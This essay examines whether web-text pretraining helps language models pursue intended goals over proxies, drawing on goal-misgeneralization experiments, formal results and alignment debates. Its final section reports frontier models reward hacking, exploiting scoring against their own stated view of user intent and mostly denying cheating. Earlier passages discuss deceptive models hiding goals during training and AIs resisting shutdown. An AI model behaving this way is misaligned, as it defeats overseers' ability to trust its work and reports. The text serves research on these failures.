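# Does internet-scale pretraining separate intended goals from their proxies?

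## Goals, proxies and the question about web data

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, even though its training feedback was correct. It can happen because more than one goal usually fits the system's behaviour in training. The intended goal is what the developers want the system to pursue. A proxy is a different goal that leads to the same behaviour in some situations. In those situations, nobody can tell from the behaviour which goal the system has learned, and training does not favour one over the other.

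A separating case is a situation in which pursuing the goal and pursuing the proxy lead to different actions. If a dataset contains no separating case for a goal and a proxy, the two are confounded in that data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines this ambiguity. Researchers first demonstrated the problem in small video games, where they controlled every training example. Language models raise a different question because they are first trained on an enormous amount of internet text, which describes many situations in which goals and proxies lead to different actions.

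### Two stages of training

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into several stages. In the pretraining stage, which takes weeks or months, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples from across the internet. Given the beginning of a passage, a language model assigns probabilities to what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal connections to improve its next prediction. The result is a base model, which has broad information about the world but isn't specialized for any particular task.

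In fine-tuning, developers may train the model further on chosen examples of good answers, or they may use reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs receive a reward, a score that is higher for more desirable outputs. The grader is the person, model or program whose judgement sets the reward or the label. When the reward is based on human preferences, people are the graders, either directly or through a model of their judgements. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer. Pretraining has no grader in this sense, because the next word of the document determines whether a prediction was right, and nobody has to approve of what the document describes.

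Graders make mistakes, and a system may learn to exploit them. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, call this specification gaming and distinguish it from goal misgeneralization. A system that games its specification scores well by the grader's measure, while one whose goal has misgeneralized would score badly by that measure in a new situation because it is pursuing a different goal.

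In practice, it can be hard to tell goal misgeneralization from specification gaming. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a follow-up post by the same researchers, discusses InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that would give advice on robbing a grocery store, although its developers wanted it to be harmless as well as helpful. The human labellers had instructions to put helpfulness first during training, and the developers guessed that some would have scored such answers highly and others poorly. The post proposes classifying the case by whether the labellers would have preferred a polite refusal, a judgement they never gave. If they would have, the model's goal had misgeneralized, and if not, the model was gaming its specification.

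### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform game. According to OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, the player has to get past obstacles to collect a single coin at the end of each level, and a program generates the levels so that researchers have a large supply. The player starts on the left and the coin is at the far right.

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward for reaching the coin. They then put the coin in random, reachable places. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, though they occasionally ran into the coin by accident. They had kept their skill at the game on the new levels without pursuing the intended goal.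 The researchers first called this an objective robustness failure and, in a later version of the work, goal misgeneralization.

"Reach the end of the level" only approximately describes what the agents had learned. Each agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a coin had no discernible effect on them. Koch and colleagues then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. If the actor and critic had shared a goal, the agent should have stayed at the wall, where the estimate peaked. Instead, it went through the wall and kept moving right on all 114 occasions. The training levels had confounded the coin with both the wall and rightward movement, and the actor and critic had learned different proxies.

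The same team trained separate agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of cases, then tested them all with the coin always placed randomly. They counted how often an agent died or got stuck (a failure of skill) and how often it reached the end without the coin (a failure of goal). Failures of goal became rarer as the share rose. Most of the improvement came at 2%, which cut these failures to about a third of the rate at 0% on the published chart. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe the result more strongly in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, saying that 2% is enough to prevent goal misgeneralization in this game.

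That figure may not hold for other tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games and varied the share of separating levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In one game, a piece of cheese usually lies in the top-left corner, and agents trained in the ordinary way kept heading for the corner until roughly 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. A game with keys and chests also needed about 10%. In the third game, where the cheese usually sits on a dish, 1% was enough. Rare cases may fail to correct the agent because an agent that always pursues the proxy loses reward only on the separating levels. If those make up one level in a thousand, its average score is so close to the best possible that training may not change its behavior.

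### The same failure in a language model

Koch and colleagues arranged for the coin and the wall to coincide, but the failure can also occur without such an arrangement. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, alongside an expert agent that was already doing so. It learned to follow the expert because that earned reward. When the researchers replaced the expert with an agent that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the learning agent followed that one too, even though it could observe that it was now receiving negative reward.

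The failure can also occur without reinforcement learning. The same researchers gave Gopher, a language model from DeepMind, the task of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the value of each unknown. The prompt contained ten worked examples, each with two unknowns. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it could have answered at once, but it asked a redundant question such as "What's 6?". A question came before the answer in all ten examples, so they did not distinguish "find out what is missing" from "ask the user something first".

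The researchers deliberately designed this task so that a model might come to value gathering information for its own sake. One of them recalled in the discussion of *more examples of goal misgeneralization* that the idea worked immediately. Other ideas failed. For instance, the researchers suspected that a model that summarized news articles would learn the goal of stating real-world facts, and would therefore invent some when summarizing an essay that contained none. The model did sometimes make up facts, but its behaviour was mostly strange and showed no sign of competently pursuing a wrong goal. The Gopher case therefore shows that the failure can occur in a language model, but not how often it does. It also involved no fine-tuning, since the ten examples were in the prompt and the model's weights did not change after pretraining.

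Both experiments are now dated. The CoinRun agents were trained only on CoinRun, and Gopher is several generations behind the models in use in late 2026. But the general argument they illustrate has lasted.

### Why more of the same data cannot help

The CoinRun agents had plenty of training data. Suppose that an agent whose goal is the coin and one whose goal is the right-hand end of the level act alike in every training level. Both then earn the same reward in every level drawn from the same source. An observer who initially thought the end was three times as likely as the coin to become the agent's goal would have no reason to change those odds after 200 million steps. More levels make the agent better at jumping over enemies, but they provide no evidence about which of the two goals it will learn.

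Much pessimism about training data rests on the premise that if a goal and its proxy always agree in a distribution, more samples from it can never tell them apart. Which one the model learns then depends on inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to arrive at some solutions more readily than at others that fit the data equally well. Koch and colleagues showed this in a maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow gem, then offered it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. Nothing in training had favoured colour over shape, but the agent went for the star almost every time, which would have been the wrong choice if its developers had wanted it to collect gems.

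Sampling more cleverly from the same source helps only if the source contains some cases that separate the goal from its proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods in which an adversary selects the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best attainable score. This tended to pick out rare separating levels and train the agent on them more often. In most of the tests, it kept the agent on the intended goal even when separating levels made up too small a share for ordinary training to succeed. An adversary that can only replay levels from the original source cannot do this if the source has no separating levels. One that edits levels could still prevent the failure, provided its edits could create separating levels.

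### Web text as a source of separating cases

The premise is correct for distributions in which goal and proxy always agree. It is much less certain when applied to language models, because goal and proxy do not always agree in web text. No developer picked that text to show one kind of situation. People write about aims that succeed or go wrong, rules that defeat their own purpose, and the difference between what somebody meant and what they said.

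Web text distinguishes even the two goals that are confused in CoinRun, collecting coins and reaching the end of the level. Guides to platform games list the places where coins are hidden, while speedrunners, who try to finish a game as fast as they can, explain which coins to leave behind. To predict both kinds of text well, a model has to keep track of the difference between the two goals. If such a model later learned to play from levels with the coin always on the right, those levels would still be confounded, but the model's training data as a whole would not be. Koch and colleagues remark that where many patterns explain the training data equally well, practitioners may need to supply additional information to choose between them. Pretraining might provide that information on a larger scale than anyone could by moving the coins.

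This reply is incomplete, however, because the levels with a displaced coin both showed the agent that the coin and the end of the level can be in different places and rewarded it for going to the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that a reliable reward favouring the intended goal is available in the levels that separate the two goals. A speedrunner's guide comes with no such reward. A model can learn from it that the two aims differ without learning which one its developers want, and it could know what they want without pursuing it. Gopher's behaviour is a small warning on this point. People ordinarily just answer when they need no further information, and web text is full of examples, yet ten examples in a prompt were enough to make the model ask what 6 was.

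A capable model makes the gap wider. Shah and colleagues compare a system that does what its designers intend with a deceptive one that wants something else and understands that it would be penalized for showing this. The two behave identically throughout training. A model's knowledge of the difference between the two goals doesn't prevent this deception, because the deceptive system uses that knowledge to hide its goal.

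Web text may also fail to separate some goals from their proxies. People wrote most of it, and people or their stand-ins do much of the grading in fine-tuning, so what people approve of and what they intend could be correlated in both pretraining and fine-tuning. A model could then become reward-seeking, acting on its beliefs about what the grader rewards even against what users or developers want.

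Whether pretraining answers the old argument therefore depends on which goals human text separates from their proxies, and on whether that separation determines what a model pursues after fine-tuning.

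## When data separate a goal from a proxy

How much a separating case helps depends on where in training it occurs. Friedl, Ward and colleagues define this precisely in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their paper is mainly about how to train an AI system to report what it believes, but the definitions apply to any goal.

### Ambiguity, divergence and Lemma 1

An environment, M, is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. A distribution, σ, specifies how likely the variables' different values are. The temperature averages 10°C in one σ and 20°C in another, which covers reports from a hotter country. S is the set of distributions available for training, usually much smaller than the set of all distributions on M.

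A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions from what the agent can observe. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and a policy is optimal for a utility function in σ if no other policy has a higher expected utility there. The utility function U is the training objective, which rewards the intended goal as long as the feedback is correct. Ũ is another utility function that the agent might end up pursuing, such as a proxy.

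Training is ambiguous between U and Ũ if the two have the same optimal policies for every σ in S. Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity, and it formalizes the idea that the training data confound a goal and a proxy. Ũ substantially diverges from U if, for at least one σ in the full set, every policy optimal for Ũ is very suboptimal for U. CoinRun meets both conditions because the coin is at the far right in every level in S, and U and Ũ diverge in a level where the coin is elsewhere.

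On this account, an agent's goal misgeneralizes if its policies are optimal for U on every σ in S, but on some new distributions are optimal for a different Ũ and very suboptimal for U. The requirement that they be optimal for Ũ is meant to exclude agents that merely become incompetent. Taken literally, it is too loose to do so, because almost any behaviour, including aimless wandering, maximizes some Ũ. The definition also sets no threshold for "very suboptimal". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes a similar gap in the later version of the CoinRun work, which formally defines goal-directedness but not low reward.

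Lemma 1 concerns a training method that may produce any agent whose policies are optimal for U across S. If training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the method may produce an agent whose goal misgeneralizes. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, its policies on S are also optimal for U, so the method may produce it. Because of the divergence, it does very badly by U on some σ outside S.

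This proof uses only half of the ambiguity condition. It needs every policy that is optimal for Ũ on S to be optimal for U, but not the reverse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this one-way condition to define a level that fails to distinguish a goal from its proxy. In their game where the cheese is usually in the corner, a program places walls at random, and they sometimes block every path to the cheese. Every policy is then equally good at reaching the cheese, so heading for the corner is optimal even when the cheese is elsewhere, and the level doesn't distinguish the goal from its proxy.

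Lemma 1 shows only that an outcome is possible, because it assumes only that the outcome is possible. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. This definition describes what the developers don't know and involves no probabilities. Suppose that a method produced the intended goal in 999 runs out of 1,000, and the developers could not rule out the remaining case. The lemma would apply to this method just as it would to one that produced the proxy 999 times.

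Informal arguments about AI motives have the same gap. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that people have predicted AIs that intrinsically pursue reward, AIs with a mixture of context-dependent habits, and AIs with almost arbitrary long-term goals. All these predictions share the justification that an AI with the motive in question would behave well by the standards of reinforcement learning. Because this justification applies to all of them, it can't show which is most likely, and finding out takes experiments. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a problem of predicting from an agent's training how it will act in unfamiliar environments. It covers more than 100 ways of training agents and tests each on over 250 new environments.

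### A thousand reports and twenty more

Suppose a model writes reports on companies' accounts. In each of 1,000 cases it can file one of two reports, only one of which is true, and it earns one point if a reviewer approves the report. In all 1,000 cases the reviewer would approve the true report and reject the false one. A model that aims to file true reports earns the maximum of 1,000 points, and so does a model that aims to file whatever the reviewer approves. Friedl and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model learns to label code as correct or incorrect from an engineer whose labels are always right in training. The engineer would miss subtle failures in harder code, and the training labels do not determine whether the model will predict the correct label or the engineer's on such code.

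If we add 20 cases in which the reviewer would approve the false report, their effect depends on who awards the points. If an auditor with access to the bank records rewards the true report, the truth-seeking agent earns 1,020 points and the approval-seeking agent still has 1,000, so only truth-seeking remains optimal. If the reviewer continues to award the points, the scores are reversed and training favours the wrong goal.

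A third goal, to file whatever report will earn the point from whoever awards it, is optimal in both versions. An agent with this goal sides with the reviewer when the reviewer decides and with the auditor when the auditor does. Adding more rewarded cases cannot make this goal suboptimal, because it is defined in terms of the reward.

### Described cases and rewarded cases

Next, suppose the 1,000 graded cases stay as they were and the other 20 go into the pretraining text, perhaps as news stories about false accounts that a reviewer passed and an auditor later exposed. A model that cannot tell approval from truth will predict poorly how such stories continue, so training on them teaches it the difference.

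But training on the stories does not score any report the model files. A model that will later seek approval can predict the stories just as well as one that will later seek truth. Fine-tuning then rewards only the original 1,000 cases, and each agent earns 1,000 points. The table gives the points each goal earns in fine-tuning under the four arrangements.

| Goal the agent pursues | 1,000 cases in which truth and approval agree | 20 more, auditor awards the points | 20 more, reviewer awards the points | 20 more, only in pretraining text |
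|---|---|---|---|---|
| File the true report | 1,000 | 1,020 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| File what the reviewer approves | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,020 | 1,000 |
| File whatever earns the point | 1,000 | 1,020 | 1,020 | 1,000 |

The first and last columns are identical because text that only describes a separating case, such as a news story, does not change the reward for either goal. Adding more descriptions does not change it either.

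Described and rewarded cases bear on different assumptions of Lemma 1. A rewarded case adds to S a distribution on which U and Ũ have different optimal policies, which ends the ambiguity. A described case leaves the ambiguity in place and can only affect the other assumption, that the method may produce any agent that is optimal for U on S. Friedl and colleagues treat a training algorithm as something that takes an initial agent and a dataset and returns a new agent. Pretraining changes the initial agent. If a model that already distinguishes truth from approval reliably became truth-seeking when its 1,000 graded cases fitted both, that second assumption would fail and the lemma would not apply. Because the reward fitted both goals, the outcome would come from how the pretrained model learns.

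The effect could also go the other way, since a model that has learned what approval is can aim at it. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, gives a reason for cautious optimism. Pretraining gives a model concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in its development, and Carlsmith thinks this makes those concepts more likely to shape its motives. Humans, by contrast, lacked the concept of reproductive fitness until recently, so natural selection could not have made it one of their motives. Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand a concept without caring about it. The argument is about likelihood, which Lemma 1 leaves open, and only experiments can show how large the effect is.

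Describing a case and rewarding it can use the same training objective. Developers often fine-tune a model on written examples of good answers, using the next-word objective from pretraining. Twenty examples in which the assistant itself files the true report, although the reviewer would have preferred the other one, count as rewarded cases because a model inclined to file the other report would score worse on them. A news story about an accountant who did the same thing does not directly penalize that inclination, because it tests what the model expects accountants to do.

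### How many rewarded cases are enough

In principle, one rewarded case that separates the goal from the proxy ends the ambiguity. But training in practice stops short of the best possible score, and the approval-seeking agent in the example still earns 98% of the available points (1,000 of 1,020) when the auditor rewards the other 20 cases.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let α be the share of training levels that separate the goal from the proxy, and let scores run from 0 to 1. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere gets the best possible score on the other levels and, at worst, 0 on the separating ones. Its average score is therefore at most α below the best attainable. Let ε be the largest shortfall at which training may stop. If α is no larger than ε, training may stop at an agent that pursues the proxy. In the example, α is 20/1,020, or just under 2%,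 so training could settle on the approval-seeking agent if the permitted shortfall were 2%, but not if it were 1%. Like Lemma 1, this theorem shows what can happen and does not account for inductive bias.

In the maze games, agents could learn the proxy even when a few training levels separated it from the goal, but follow-up experiments suggest that the share of separating levels needed to prevent this depends on how long training runs. In the game with the cheese on a dish, one separating level in 1,000 was too few over the usual 200 million steps, but ordinary training gradually stopped producing dish-seeking agents when it ran longer. This fits the theorem, since longer training should reduce ε. At lower shares, longer training helped only a little, and even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

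The proxy's prominence also mattered. The researchers had encoded the dish's position in six channels of the agent's input and the cheese's in only one. When they encoded the dish in one channel as well, ordinary training was fairly robust even with few separating levels. The number of separating cases that is enough for one proxy may therefore be far too small for a more prominent one.

Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most regret, where its score falls furthest below the best attainable. The simpler method trains the agent only on a store of 4,096 levels. It repeatedly samples new levels from the original source, estimates the agent's regret on them and keeps those with the highest estimates. Levels that separate the goal from the proxy accumulate in the store while the agent fails on them. A second method also makes copies of stored levels with different walls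 or starting positions, so one rare level can become many. In the accounts example, if the 20 cases made up half of the training, the approval-seeking agent's average would fall from 98% to 50%.

It matters that the methods select for regret, not just for low scores. When the researchers selected the lowest-scoring levels instead, the store filled with mazes where the agent could gain nothing. In the corner game, the agent had no path to the cheese in about 80% of stored levels for most training mixtures, and it failed to learn even the ordinary levels.

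In theory, an agent within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret would also be within ε of the best score on any mixture of the levels. The more flexible method approached this when the researchers supplied the true best score for each level. It then worked in all three games at every nonzero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000. Without the true best scores, it had to use the best score the agent had achieved on each level. This made it worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests, because agents rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests and the method therefore underestimated their regret.

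The same difficulty would be worse for the 20 reports. The approval-seeking agent has zero regret under the reviewer's scoring, so only someone who knows which report is true can detect its regret. The method can make good use of scarce feedback, but it cannot correct wrong feedback.

### Which remaining differences matter

No finite set of rewarded cases excludes every rival goal. After 1,020 correctly rewarded reports, some goals still match truth on all of them but differ from it elsewhere, for example only in reports on companies with offices on the Moon. Such a goal can count as substantially divergent, because the definition requires only one bad distribution in the full set. If safety required ruling out every such goal, no amount of data would be enough.

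Carlsmith argues that safety requires much less. Carlsmith's essay responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training will leave AIs with a tangle of strange drives and that a superintelligent AI with such drives would be catastrophic. Carlsmith finds the strange drives plausible but questions whether they would lead to catastrophe. On this view, safety depends on how the AI behaves on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, meaning those that give it a real option to go rogue, for instance by resisting shutdown or seizing power. On these inputs, the AI has to follow its instructions or at least do something that isn't catastrophic. In the terms of Lemma 1, a divergence on some σ matters in practice only if the agent will encounter that σ and its failure there would be serious.

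Carlsmith imagines two AIs that are alike except that honesty motivates one and "schmonesty" motivates the other, where schmonesty is a concept that leads to honest behaviour throughout training but differs from honesty in certain cases. If honesty is enough to keep the first AI safe, schmonesty may be enough for the second, provided the two concepts also agree in the new situations that matter. People can usually trust each other even though their concepts of honesty differ a little. Similarly, image classifiers are reliable enough for many uses, although some altered pictures fool them that would not fool a person.

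Small errors in a concept are more dangerous in some uses than in others. Recognizing a cat in an unfamiliar photograph takes a less exact concept of a cat than making the most cat-like image possible, because searching for an extreme tends to find the cases the concept gets wrong. Carlsmith therefore expects a slightly wrong rule against lying, which filters out certain actions, to be safer than a slightly wrong long-term aim that the AI pursues as hard as it can. Any long-term aim also gives the AI a reason to acquire power.

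One objection is that a superintelligent AI will constantly be in situations unlike its training, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, because it will have more options. Carlsmith replies that developers might increase an AI's abilities only where it has no opportunity to go rogue, test it at that level, and continue training it on the tasks it performs. A reader objects in the comments that an AI planning towards a difficult task will treat its scruples as obstacles and look for ways around them, a problem Carlsmith acknowledges in the essay. The honesty example also assumes that neither AI is behaving well merely to mislead its developers, so it offers no reassurance about deception. Despite his argument, Carlsmith calls relying on AIs with such motives "extremely scary".

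The argument is most convincing for rival goals that differ from the intended one only in remote or harmless cases, such as the goal that goes wrong just for companies on the Moon. It is less convincing for the reviewer's approval, which differs from truth wherever the reviewer is mistaken, and people most need a model's report on matters they cannot easily check themselves.

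## What human text already separates

Mistaken reviewers are a common subject in human writing. Newspapers describe auditors who approved invented profits, and novels often feature people who trusted the wrong adviser. Such cases separate the goal from the proxy, and the author usually explains how the two differed. The optimistic view of pretraining starts from how much of this text exists and what a model must learn to predict it.

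### Why prediction requires the distinction

Suppose a king in a story plans a reckless attack. A courtier praises the plan to the king but writes to his brother that it will fail, and later in the story it fails. The courtier's speech depends on what the king wants to hear, the letter on what the courtier believes, and the outcome of the battle on the quality of the plan. A model that tracked only whether the plan was "good" would predict at least one of these passages badly. It would do better if its internal state represented what the king approves of separately from what will work.

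For a rough estimate of the gain, suppose that 90% of the plans that kings approve in such stories succeed, and that earlier chapters give an attentive reader enough hints to tell which ones. A model that relies on approval alone does best by always giving success a 90% probability. Its average loss, the quantity that pretraining minimizes, is then about 0.47 bits per outcome. Using the hints could bring this loss close to zero. If only 1% of approved plans failed, the available gain would shrink to about 0.08 bits, so the pressure to learn a distinction is strongest when writers draw it often.

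There is some direct evidence that prediction produces internal records of this kind. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) discusses an experiment in which a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello formed an internal record of the board. When researchers altered that record, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike those in its training data. A courtier's motives are harder to track than the pieces on a board, but tracking them also improves prediction.

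### Five pairs that text separates

Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that an AI aligned with people's instructions would differ significantly from one aligned with their intentions, their revealed preferences (what their choices suggest they want), their ideal preferences, their interests or their values. People already distinguish between several of these in ordinary writing.

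In stories about literal-minded servants, the instructions differ from what the speaker intended. Barnett's *evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) describes two that AI researchers have used. In one, somebody wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a building, and a genie throws her out of it instead of carrying her to safety. In the other, from the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse tells a magical broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. The same distinction arises in law, where scholars have argued since the 1950s about whether a ban on vehicles in a park would forbid a war memorial that includes a working army truck. It also appears in the literature on the "work to rule", a form of industrial action in which employees slow the job down by following every regulation exactly.

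A measure can also diverge from what it is supposed to measure. People complain about schools that teach to the test and about police forces that reclassify crimes to improve their figures. AI researchers have added other examples. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting points instead of finishing the race. That agent was not trained on text, but a language model today may well have been trained on accounts of what it did.

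Reports of exposed frauds distinguish what people believed from what was true. Enron's auditors approved its accounts for years before the company collapsed in 2001, and the web holds both admiring coverage from before the collapse and court records from after it. The web also records honest errors and their corrections. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and when Johann Galle first observed the planet in September 1846, he corrected its calculated position by one degree. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses this case to show how a hidden fact can later become observable. Training on texts from before and after a discovery exposes a model to both the best available belief and its correction, but there is no such record for errors that nobody ever discovered.

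Human text distinguishes pleasing someone from helping them. Flatterers are among the oldest characters in literature. King Lear gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him and banishes the one who won't, and the audience knows long before he does that she is the one who loves him. The same distinction appears in advice columns and in patients' accounts of doctors who prescribed whatever they asked for.

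The last pair is what a person chooses and what is good for them. A video site's records might show only that somebody watched until three in the morning, while their diary describes how much they regretted it. Memoirs of addiction describe this conflict in detail, and the writer was often aware of it at the time.

In all five pairs, the text often judges the behaviour as well as describing it. Writers blame the flatterer and the fraudulent accountant, and they call the broom's behaviour a mistake. A model that predicts these judgements learns that the intended goal and its proxy differ, and which one people usually say they want. This is the strongest form of the argument for web text, though the model is still trained on descriptions of these cases rather than on rewards.

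### Wentworth's route from prediction to values

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made an early version of this case in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He considers whether ordinary deep learning might produce an AI that pursues human values without any special technique to instill them, and thinks this is plausible but unlikely.

Good predictions do not guarantee that a system has a concept in a form that later training can use. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the facts about its trees, but no simple part of it would stand for "tree". Similarly, a perfect molecular simulation of some people would predict everything they did without containing a usable concept of their values.

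Neural networks often have a simple internal feature for trees, sometimes a single artificial neuron. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to things far away and discards the rest. The exact position of each cell in a trunk, for example, makes no predictable difference on the other side of the forest. A network cannot simulate every molecule, so it has to use such summaries. Trees, like human values, are an untidy product of evolution, yet networks can still represent them simply. Wentworth gives a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict will end up with a simple representation of human values.

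Any fine-tuning data about what people want are only a proxy, because an imperfect process collected them. But suppose the labels are so noisy that they fit real human values about as well as they fit anything else. A model that already has a simple representation of those values can score well by using it, and may never learn to do slightly better by modelling the labelling process. In that case, training on the proxy would have led the model to the intended goal.

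This path needs data good enough to point to human values, yet too poor for the model to work out how the labels were made. Wentworth writes, "This window may not even exist." He puts the chance of success at 10–20% given a simple representation of values, and the overall chance at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He most expects failure through deception, which includes developers unwittingly selecting systems for looking as if they work.

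Better pretraining could narrow this window. The text from which models learn about human values also covers human graders, including their instructions, habits and typical mistakes. Models in 2020 had learned little about how AI companies collect labels. The web has since filled with descriptions of that process, so both the process and the values have become easier to model.

### Barnett and the question of caring

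By 2023, GPT-4 had made part of this debate more concrete. Leading members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky and Soares, have long argued that alignment is very hard. One difficulty they raised was the value identification problem, which is how to specify a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. Barnett points out that GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally does what users mean when their literal words suggest something else. In Barnett's view, developers could soon ask such a model whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's. Barnett concludes that value identification is easier than MIRI had suggested and that MIRI's researchers should become somewhat more optimistic.

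Barnett argues that MIRI named two hard problems, specifying human values and getting an AI to pursue them, and that language models have gone a long way towards solving the first. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI expected advanced AI to misunderstand them.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks that making a system's beliefs accurate is straightforward in theory but shaping its preferences is hard, and that success at the first is little evidence of success at the second. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, illustrates this gap between beliefs and preferences with humans, who do not decide that contraception is wrong when they learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

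Another reply in the discussion compares consulting GPT-4 to dialling a random number and asking whoever answers what is good. The phone call would also give an AI access to human judgement, but nobody thinks it would solve alignment. Defenders of Barnett's position answer that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and share its knowledge of the situation. This answers the practical objection but does not explain why the AI would act on the advice.

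One commenter makes the dispute more precise by asking which goal is simplest to specify once a model has a detailed picture of the world. If that picture includes human values, a training method biased toward simple solutions needs to add only a pointer to them. This supports Barnett, since a complex goal becomes simple to specify. But the picture also includes the grader's approval, and a pointer to that may be just as simple or simpler. Pretraining makes both goals easier to specify, and the argument holds only if it does this more for the intended goal.

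The participants also disagree about which concepts human text contains. One objects that developers of a very powerful AI would want it to have properties that play no part in everyday human life, such as corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction and shutdown. Another replies that people do write about these ideas, and that corrigibility is an elaboration of continuing to do what certain people tell you. A third asks the sceptics for evidence that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and has none of them itself. This is a fair demand, because a model's good behaviour is some evidence about its motives, even if a reward-seeking model would often behave the same way.

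### What a capable agent has to know

Richens and Everitt support the optimistic argument mathematically, at least where it concerns knowledge. They conclude that an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes must have learned a causal model, which specifies how each variable responds when something from outside changes another. They compare such an agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor cannot experiment with random decisions, so to assess the patients' risks well, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

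In the formal version, the agent learns which change has occurred and chooses a policy with regret δ. The first theorem covers an agent with zero regret under every mixture of a large class of changes. For almost all environments of the kind studied, the agent's policies alone are enough to reconstruct the causal relations and probabilities of every variable that influences the utility. In the proof, the probabilities follow from the points where the agent's best decision switches as the mixture of changes is gradually adjusted. A second theorem allows some regret and recovers an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

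These theorems assume that the agent's decision affects utility directly, not by changing the environment. This excludes most multi-step tasks, though Richens and Everitt expect the theorems to extend to them. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), studies agents that receive a range of goals, and finds that an optimal agent concerned only with immediate results need not learn how its actions change the world. The theorems also do not show that pretraining supplies a causal model. If the training data do not determine the causal relations, no agent can learn them from those data, even if it would benefit from knowing them.

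Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's goal, its utility function, is known, and they exclude changes to it. Their third theorem shows that an agent with an accurate causal model can find the best policy for any utility function that depends on the same variables. The same causal knowledge would therefore help both an agent whose goal is to file true reports and one whose goal is to file whatever the reviewer believes.

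Under the theorems, the approval-seeking agent may even need to model more than the truth-seeking one. The facts influence the evidence, and the evidence influences what the reviewer believes, so an agent that reliably matches the reviewer's belief under all these changes has to model the facts, the evidence and the reviewer. An agent that aims only at the truth doesn't need to model the reviewer unless the reviewer's opinion is useful evidence. A robust approval-seeker therefore needs a detailed understanding of where approval and truth diverge, though a truth-seeker can also have one.

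### Models that recognize the intended goal and pursue the proxy

Older agents could pursue a proxy without knowing there was an alternative. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) makes this point about the boat-racing agent, which had no general knowledge of what the objects in its game represented. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got high scores on some programming tasks by exploiting the scoring system without solving the problem. But when the testers asked o3 whether one such plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten.

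METR then added various instructions to the prompt for one task and ran each version 20 times. Asking o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it planned to exploit the scoring in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, it planned to do so in 14 of 20 runs. Human participants had a financial incentive to score well on METR's tasks, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way.

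These figures come from tasks chosen because cheating had appeared in them. Across HCAST, a larger collection of tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs, although METR may have missed some cases. On certain tasks, the model reliably said that its behavior did match the user's intention. It may also have treated some tasks as games in which finding a loophole was part of the challenge. Still, misunderstanding the user cannot easily explain why a model cheats after being told not to and identifying its own plan as contrary to the user's intention. METR suggests that its tests are more like the settings in which reinforcement learning rewards high scores than those in which models learn to follow instructions.

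The behaviour continued after o3. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. A denial is weaker evidence of knowledge than o3's answers, because a model that denies cheating may not classify what it did as cheating.

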